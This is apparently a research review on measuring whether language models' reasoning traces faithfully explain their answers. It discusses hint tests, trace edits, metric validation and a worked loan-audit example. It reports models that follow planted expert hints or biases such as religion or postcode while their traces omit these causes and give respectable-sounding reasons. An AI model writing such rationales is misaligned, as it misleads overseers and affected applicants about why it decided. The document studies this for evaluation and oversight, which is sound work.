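Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. It follows the edit in 560 of those cases and in 180 of the 300 it got wrong. A researcher who keeps only the correct answers will report 560 / 700, or 80 per cent. The rate over all the questions is 740 / 1,000, or 74 per cent. The formula gives the same six points:

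Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1) = (0.56 − 0.74 × 0.70) / 0.70 = 0.042 / 0.70 = 0.06

The shift also equals the share of wrong answers times the difference between the two groups in how often the model follows edits, here 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.06. The filter therefore makes no difference if the model is always right, or if it follows edits equally often whether it was right or wrong. It matters most when the model makes many mistakes and the two rates differ widely.

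Pan and Pan measured the shift on arithmetic problems with linked steps. They changed one intermediate value and used a program to calculate the correct new answer. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original problems. It gave the correct new answer for 58.1 per cent of the problems it had solved and 50.7 per cent of all the problems, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models that made mistakes had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the two smaller gaps could have been due to chance.

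These figures may not carry over to the trace edits described earlier. Pan and Pan put the changed value into the problem and gave the model the altered problem as a new task, so A measures whether the model could solve it, not whether the model followed a change to a trace it had written. A model that can solve a problem can usually solve a slightly different version, so some positive covariance was likely from the start.

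Problems with fewer operations were easier and made up more of the filtered sample. Differences between problems of different lengths accounted for 42.8 per cent of the gap, or about 3.1 points, and the other 4.2 points remain unexplained. The number of operations is also a rough measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3 gave the right new answer more often on problems with eleven operations than on those with three to eight. In theory, a filter could even reverse the ranking of two models. In one of Pan and Pan's constructed examples, one model follows 45 per cent of edits overall and the other 70 per cent, but among correct answers the rates are 50.4 and 30.8 per cent. This reversal requires models that often reach answers by a shortcut, and their main experiments detected no shortcuts.

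Their review of 18 papers found that papers that filter for correctness usually do so in particular analyses rather than throughout. For instance, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for shortcuts only in correct solutions to Putnam mathematics competition problems, but used both correct and incorrect answers when they compared reversed questions.

The same algebra applies to other filters, where C is the condition for including a case in the sample. A hint test by design keeps only the answers that switched to the hint, so it scores each model on a different set of cases. In Young's data, the same questions and hints produced 1,308 switched answers from Qwen3.5-27B and 612 from Seed-1.6-Flash. A model that switches only on questions that are hard for it may write different traces from one that also switches on easy questions.

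### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. A typical test changes the model's input and compares what the model writes before and after. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its answers by one process and its explanations by another, and the two could still fit together.

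They ran eight existing tests on 11 open models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. On one task, the tests rated between 1 and 65 per cent of Llama 2 7B's explanations as faithful. Some of this range arises because the tests covered both traces and explanations written after the answer, but the tests of traces alone still ranged from 1 to 58 per cent. GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly reacted to any change on this task. Neither the hint nor truncation ever changed its answer, so it scored 100 per cent on the hint test and 0 per cent on the truncation test.

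Parcalabescu and Frank's argument is convincing for explanations that a model writes after its answer, but it goes too far for trace edits. If an edit reliably changes the answer in the predicted way, the answer causally depends on the trace, whatever happens inside the network. They are still right to resist the word "faithfulness", because the trace may not be an accurate report even when the answer depends on it.

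*Position* (2026) also treats hint tests and trace edits as forms of self-consistency, and proposes using them to train models. By Parcalabescu and Frank's reasoning, such training could make a model's statements fit its behaviour better without connecting them to the process that produced the behaviour.

### Testing the tests

To test whether a metric detects faithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created some by altering the information a model encodes. For example, one copy of a model might encode that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both would answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" would be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

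They gave each metric both explanations for the same copy and counted how often it scored the faithful one higher, with ties counting as half. A metric that scored at random would get 0.5. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Questions needing several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the trace with filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
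| Truncation | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Planting a mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Only filler was consistently better than chance. The metrics in the first four rows also measure how far the probability of the answer moved, which is a finer scale than many published studies use. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, none of these four metrics scored above 0.58 with Qwen on any task.

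Simulatability could hardly distinguish the two explanations in this experiment, because both support the answer "no" and an observer will predict "no" after reading either. The result is weak evidence about tests such as that of Mayne and colleagues, in which the observer predicts the answer to a changed question.

The known truth is also less certain than it sounds. In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the model's beliefs by adding a statement to its prompt, and they used explanations constructed to match that statement, not ones the model had written. In a fourth task, on analogies, the attempted changes often failed, and Zaman and Srivastava call those results unreliable.

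Planting a mistake tests whether the answer depends on the trace, whereas the constructed pairs differ in whether the explanation accurately reports the model's reason. Low scores in this table are therefore good evidence that dependence is a poor proxy for accuracy, but they don't show that the edits measure dependence badly.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, obtained known cases differently, using tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Their benchmark keeps responses that are correct outright or follow a wrong hint. Metrics that rely on edits scored below chance, so they tended to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied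 Explanations* cautions that such ground truth is tied to particular tasks and may not generalise.

### Where models are wrong

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared faithfulness metrics with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, in which people had marked 1,303 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They measured how well each metric separated the two groups by its AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Of the traces marked unfaithful, 69 per cent had wrong answers. Calling a trace unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.70, and none of the purpose-built metrics did better.

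Among wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, although the samples were too small to rule out modest effects. GPT-4o mini, asked to judge the traces without seeing the correct answers, scored 0.83 on traces with correct answers and 0.68 on those with wrong ones. The scores help least when an answer is wrong, which is when readers have most reason to ask what went wrong.

A metric that removes one step at a time and measures how much the answer's probability changes did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.35. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can also restore the missing step, so the probability hardly changes and its trace scores as unfaithful. A model justifying an answer it couldn't otherwise reach depends on the text, so its trace scores as faithful. If they are right, the metric measures dependence on the text reasonably well and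 is misleading only when researchers call the result faithfulness.

The human labels are also doubtful if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading. Angdembay and colleagues concede that the annotators plausibly knew which answers were correct, so the 69 per cent may partly reflect how people assign blame. They therefore repeated the comparison with labels derived from hints instead of human judgements, and the step-removal metric again did worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.39 and 0.25 for two models. But the faithful traces in this comparison all came from problems the model could solve without a hint, so its answers would be expected to depend little on the text.

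If several metrics measured one construct, they should at least rise and fall together, as social scientists expect of related questionnaire items. Sun and colleagues tested this by training three small models to write traces that scored well on one metric, then scoring the traces on others. Training on a score based on one kind of trace edit improved scores based on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second. By chance, about 36 of 72 would have improved. Training on a score based on unlearning steps carried over more consistently, improving other metrics in 47 of 55 comparisons. The metrics seem to overlap, but not enough for one to replace another.

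### Which comparisons are in doubt

Comparisons between studies are the least reliable. Scoring the same traces with the panel instead of Sonnet raises DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's data from 74.8 to 94.8 per cent. This 20-point increase is more than half the gap between Young's original figure and the one from Chen and colleagues.

Using one judge for every model in a study makes their scores easier to compare, but the judge may still work better on some models' writing than on others'. Replacing Sonnet with the panel as the judge lowered one model's rate by 9 points and raised another's by 31. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned its use of hints more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but the difference was 14 points, well within that range.

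The top and bottom of Young's ranking of 12 models are less doubtful than the middle. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last with all three classifiers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale comes first or second. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models also score higher than the older ones with every classifier.

Filtering could affect Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's comparison of two Qwen3 models, because only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs passed their filter. If the smaller model had followed patches 20 percentage points less often in the other 130 runs, its score over all 250 runs would be about 10 points lower than they reported.

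Scores based on how often an answer changes without the trace have a different problem when they are used to compare large and small models. According to Angdembay and colleagues' summary, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* showed that such scores largely track accuracy. Lanham and colleagues' larger models may have changed their answers less because they could answer more questions unaided. They would then have needed the trace less, but that is no evidence that their traces were less accurate reports of how they reached their answers.

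Fu and colleagues avoided two of these errors when they compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. They measured how accuracy changed after an edit, which doesn't require a judge to interpret the trace or a filter for correct answers. Their result still concerns only dependence, so it can't show that reasoning models report their reasons more accurately.

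## What a test must show before a trace counts as an explanation

Editing a trace can show that the answer depends on it, and a hint test can show that the trace omits a cause. Neither result is enough to say that the trace explains the answer. Two papers from 2026 set out how much evidence such a claim needs, though neither is mainly about reasoning traces.

### Wang's standard for explaining human choices

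Wang writes about researchers who use language models to study people. Given a description of someone's situation, a model can predict what that person will choose and write a convincing reason for the choice. Wang separates three claims about such a model. Decision prediction means the model captures patterns in what people choose, and accuracy on new cases supports this claim. Rationale generation means the model produces coherent and plausible accounts of choices, which readers can judge. Decision explanation means evidence connects the account to whatever produced or shaped the choice.

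Wang sets four conditions for calling an account an explanation. Researchers must state what the account should be right about, such as a preference, a rule or the information a person attended to. They must show that a weaker system, which only predicts and narrates, would have failed the same test. They must choose evidence that suits the target, such as eye movements for a claim about attention. They must also limit the claim to the task, population and level of analysis they studied. Wang proposes no numerical thresholds, because a measure that suits one target may be irrelevant to another.

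Wang's worked example is a model that predicts which gambles people accept and explains their choices by loss aversion, a tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. A general dislike of risk often leads to the same choices. Either tendency could explain why a woman turns down a coin toss that would win her £110 or lose her £100. A researcher could then add £100 to every outcome, so that she chooses between a certain £100 and a toss for £210 or nothing. Someone who simply dislikes risk will probably avoid the toss again, but someone who minds losses may accept it because she can no longer lose anything. The amounts are invented, but Wang recommends changes of this kind. The researcher should also ask whether a narrator that had already seen the choice, or one that repeated textbook psychology, could have written the same rationale.

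Applying the standard to a model's own answers extends it beyond Wang's use. In Wang's setting, a trace could reflect the model's computation correctly and still be wrong about the person. When the decision is the model's own, the trace must be right about that computation. The alternative explanation that the experimenter has to rule out also changes, from a narrator that has seen the person's choice to a model that settles on its answer and then writes a trace to fit.

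### A standard for evidence from inside the network

*What Would Falsify It?* deals with explanations that a model writes after answering. The model may base such an explanation on whatever caused the answer, or it may work out a plausible one from the answer alone.

The experiments used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence saying an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models were asked why they had chosen it, they attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases. A model might still use the expert's opinion while writing its explanation and never mention it, so these low rates don't show that the explanation was written independently of that opinion.

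The study therefore examined three kinds of internal evidence that researchers often accept. Each had a control that removed information about which option the expert had named but otherwise kept the procedure as similar as possible.

One kind of evidence is that a few parts of the network produce most of the effect. In this study, the parts with the largest effects had only 1.85 times the effect of randomly chosen parts of the same type in the same layers, short of the required factor of 2. Another kind is that copying activations from the answer run into the explanation run changes what the model is about to write. This changed it by 0.194 on the study's scale, but copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert had named.

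The most elaborate test used a direction in the activations, like a probe's, that indicated which option the expert had named. Its R² on new questions was between 0.94 and 0.97. As with Shmueli's regressions, a high R² shows only an association, so the study also erased the direction and measured the effect on the explanation. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the expert's opinion. It was reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties, and with that control alone the result could have been published as positive. But erasing a direction fitted by the same method to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the real direction's effect, which failed the rule, set beforehand, that this control must produce less than half. In the two Qwen models, the effect of the real direction was either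 undetectable or negligible.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the study replaced the value along the direction instead of erasing it. But this edit was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the random one, so its size may explain the difference. In the same model, erasing the direction had a measurable effect on a preliminary set of questions but not on the test questions, which shows why researchers should fix their rules in advance.

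The study still supports three claims: the expert's opinion changed the answers, the explanations rarely mentioned it, and the network retained a record of it. The study concludes that the network's use of this record in writing the explanation is "not established", which is weaker than saying the network did not use it. The edits changed one direction at one position, in a layer chosen because the record was easiest to read there, so the network may use the information elsewhere.

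*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) used a similar control, scrambled labels, to recheck evidence that models can report on their own internal states. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, the earlier positive results did not hold up. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires such a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to say so. The dependence must also run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. This last condition cannot apply unchanged to reasoning traces, because the text may be the step that led to the answer.

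### Six requirements

Together, these standards and the experiments on traces give six requirements. The table shows what each adds to the claim that a trace explains an answer.

| Requirement | What meeting it adds to the claim |
|---|---|
| Name the factor or step that should matter | The claim is definite enough to fail a test |
| Change it and obtain the result predicted beforehand | The factor or step affects the answer |
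| Make an edit that keeps the meaning and find no change | The effect comes from the content, not from the disturbance |
| Rule out rival accounts, above all a decision made first and narrated afterwards | The trace is more than a story written to fit the answer |
| Look for causes that the trace leaves out | No decisive cause is missing among those tested |
| State the scope | The claim holds for the model, task and range of cases tested |

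A trace can count as an explanation even if its reasoning is unsound. Barez and colleagues now accept that a faithful trace may record bad reasoning, although they still include soundness among four conditions they call jointly necessary.

If a trace contains only the claim that an applicant's finances look weak, an experimenter doesn't know what to change. A definite rule is easier to test. In an experiment in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a model made predictions for 20 small datasets and stated the rule it had used. The researchers then drew the dividing line that each rule implied. Sometimes the rule and the predictions both matched the data, but the study also found substantial mismatches between the stated rules and the predictions. *Position* proposes altering the question by changing the factors given as decisive in the trace, which tests the trace's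 exact claim. The experimenter must also decide whether to change a factor in the question, which tests whether the trace is an accurate report, or a line of the trace, which tests whether the answer causally depends on it.

Pan and Pan predicted the result in advance, which prevents an experimenter from explaining any result after the fact. They also made edits that preserved the meaning and should not have changed the answer. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), an effect that appears where it should be absent casts doubt on the original finding. Drug trials include placebos for the same reason. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes sham conditions as established practice in research on models' self-reports.

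This control is not enough by itself, because a model can pass it by ignoring every edit. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed a model that reasons in internal values instead of text. Late in training, the model's accuracy rose from 79 to 97 per cent on edited problems whose answer stayed the same, but fell from 63 to 21 per cent on those whose answer changed.

The most important rival account is that the model reaches its answer first and writes the reasoning afterwards. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B answer at successive points in its traces. Its answer changed in only 32 per cent of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. This fits the rival account, but a model that checked its work and found no mistake would produce the same pattern.

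Removing a trace can also have a different effect from replacing it with an incorrect one. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with dots, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Incorrect traces often changed more answers. A model may therefore already have an answer and abandon it when the trace contradicts it. An experimenter who only plants errors could mistake this for reliance on the trace. The model might also be citing the usual reason for such cases, which the experimenter can test with cases where that reason doesn't apply.

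Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for causes that reasoning traces omit in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model proposes factors that might matter, then writes two versions of each case that differ in one factor. The researchers report a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifts decisions significantly and the tested model cites it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flips. In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. It mentioned religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points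 more often.

The method found 85 per cent of the biases that researchers had secretly planted in a model, but it can find only factors that a person or model proposes testing. Similarly, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant difference in approval rates between matched loan applications with typically White and typically Black names, but this is evidence only about names in that set of applications, not about religion or writing style.

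A test's scope matters because, as Young notes in reviewing earlier work, faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the trace. Some biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found, such as a preference for formal writing, did not appear consistently across the three kinds of decision they studied. Researchers should also report how they selected their cases, since keeping only correct answers can change the score.

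### A refused loan

Suppose a bank has a language model decide loan applications and instructs it to refuse anyone who has defaulted in the past year or whose debt repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income. One applicant earns £24,000 and would have to repay £10,800 a year. The model writes that this is 45 per cent of her income and therefore over the limit, and it refuses the loan.

The arithmetic is right and the refusal follows from it. The trace counts as a description because it gives valid steps from the application to the decision.

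An auditor gives her colleagues 200 pairs of applications. They see the model's decision on one application in each pair and predict its decision on the other. They are right 140 times without the model's traces and 170 times with them, so the traces halve their errors. Traces of this kind now also count as predictors. But the colleagues might have done equally well if the model were responding to something that usually accompanies a low income rather than to the income itself.

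The auditor then tests income. If the trace is right, the decision should change when income passes £27,000, where repayments are exactly 40 per cent of income. She runs the application 100 times at each of several incomes. The model refuses 96 times at £24,000 and 94 times at £26,500, but only 7 times at £27,500. When she writes the original income as £2,000 a month, the model refuses 95 times. To check that the traces don't cite income for every refusal, she submits 100 applications with recent defaults and low repayments. The traces cite the default in 97 of them and never cite income. The original trace now counts as a partial explanation, because it correctly reports a factor that changed the decision.

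These results don't show that the written steps contributed to the refusal. The model could have decided from the income before writing anything and then reported its reason correctly. The auditor therefore takes a second version of the application, with an income of £30,000, and swaps the two traces. If the model had already decided from the income, its answers would still depend on the application. Instead, the model refuses 91 times out of 100 when the £30,000 application comes with the £24,000 trace, and 14 times out of 100 when the £24,000 application comes with the £30,000 trace.

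The model might still have reached a decision before writing the trace and then followed the text instead. But when the auditor makes it answer the original application without a trace, it refuses only 53 times out of 100, which suggests that it had no firm decision beforehand. The trace is still a partial explanation, but it is a stronger one because its steps helped produce the refusal they describe.

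Next, the auditor changes only the applicant's postcode, and the model refuses just 38 times out of 100. When it approves the loan, it writes that 45 per cent is slightly over the limit but acceptable for someone with a steady job. It never mentions the postcode. The original trace is therefore still only a partial explanation, because it omits a decisive cause. It would lead the applicant to think she had to earn more, although her present income would probably have been enough at another address.

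The postcode may affect the answer through the written steps, by making the model more or less likely to excuse a high ratio. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B screened résumés. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified made the model more likely to refuse an interview. Changing the candidate's name, and with it the apparent gender and race, changed how often the model wrote particular kinds of sentence.

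Finally, the bank removes postcodes from the form, and the auditor repeats all her tests on the new system. The income results are the same, and none of 40 other factors, including name, age and writing style, changes the decisions by more than chance would. The model again refuses the applicant and cites the 45 per cent. This new trace counts as an explanation for this version of the model, this form and the range of incomes she tested. The original trace still does not, because the bank has changed the process that produced it. If someone later finds a decisive factor that the auditor missed, the new trace will count as only a partial explanation.

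### Is the standard too strict?

Few human loan officers could show that their reasons met these requirements, so the complaint about double standards comes up again. Barez and colleagues give three replies. People in critical fields are cross-examined and their accounts are checked against documents and other evidence, whereas researchers often use traces without any such check. Training can lead a model to hide its real objectives, which people do not normally learn to do. And it is acceptable to inspect a model's activations, but not a person's thoughts at will.

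The second reply is the weakest, because people also learn which reasons others will accept. The third is stronger when applied to experiments than to activations, which researchers still struggle to read. An auditor can give a model the same application a hundred times with a different postcode, but a loan officer would remember the application. Wang adds that psychologists treat people's statements about their reasons as data to be checked, not as direct access to causes. By that standard, a loan officer's untested reason isn't an established explanation either, so the comparison with people doesn't justify a lower standard for models.

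Another objection is that a good explanation depends on what the listener needs. The applicant wants to know what she could change, a regulator wants to know whether the bank discriminates, and an engineer wants to know which step went wrong. These needs are a good reason to choose different targets for different listeners, but they don't make an account true, and the missing postcode misleads the applicant most. Wang accepts that a rationale may count as an explanation for a user's purposes, but reserves the scientific claim for accounts with evidence about causes. The loan traces met the weaker standard of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which requires only better predictions, before the auditor had tested any causes.

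A trace can also be useful without being an explanation, as the lines about the triangle are. Barez and colleagues point out that someone watching a model for malicious intent benefits even if only some of the evidence appears in the trace.

Usefulness needs its own test, however. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models judged cases with no explanation, a real one or a placebo. They were right 45.0 per cent of the time without an explanation, 47.9 per cent with a real one and 45.8 per cent with a placebo, and the differences were not significant. The result may not apply to human readers, but it shows that a real explanation may not help.

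How useful a trace remains also depends on how it falls short. Barez and colleagues regard a trace that omits an internal shortcut as incomplete but not false, and still useful if other tests support it. They consider a trace that leaves a correction unstated partly useful, and one that gives respectable reasons for a biased answer actively misleading. The original loan trace is misleading in this sense, even though everything it says about the applicant's income is true.
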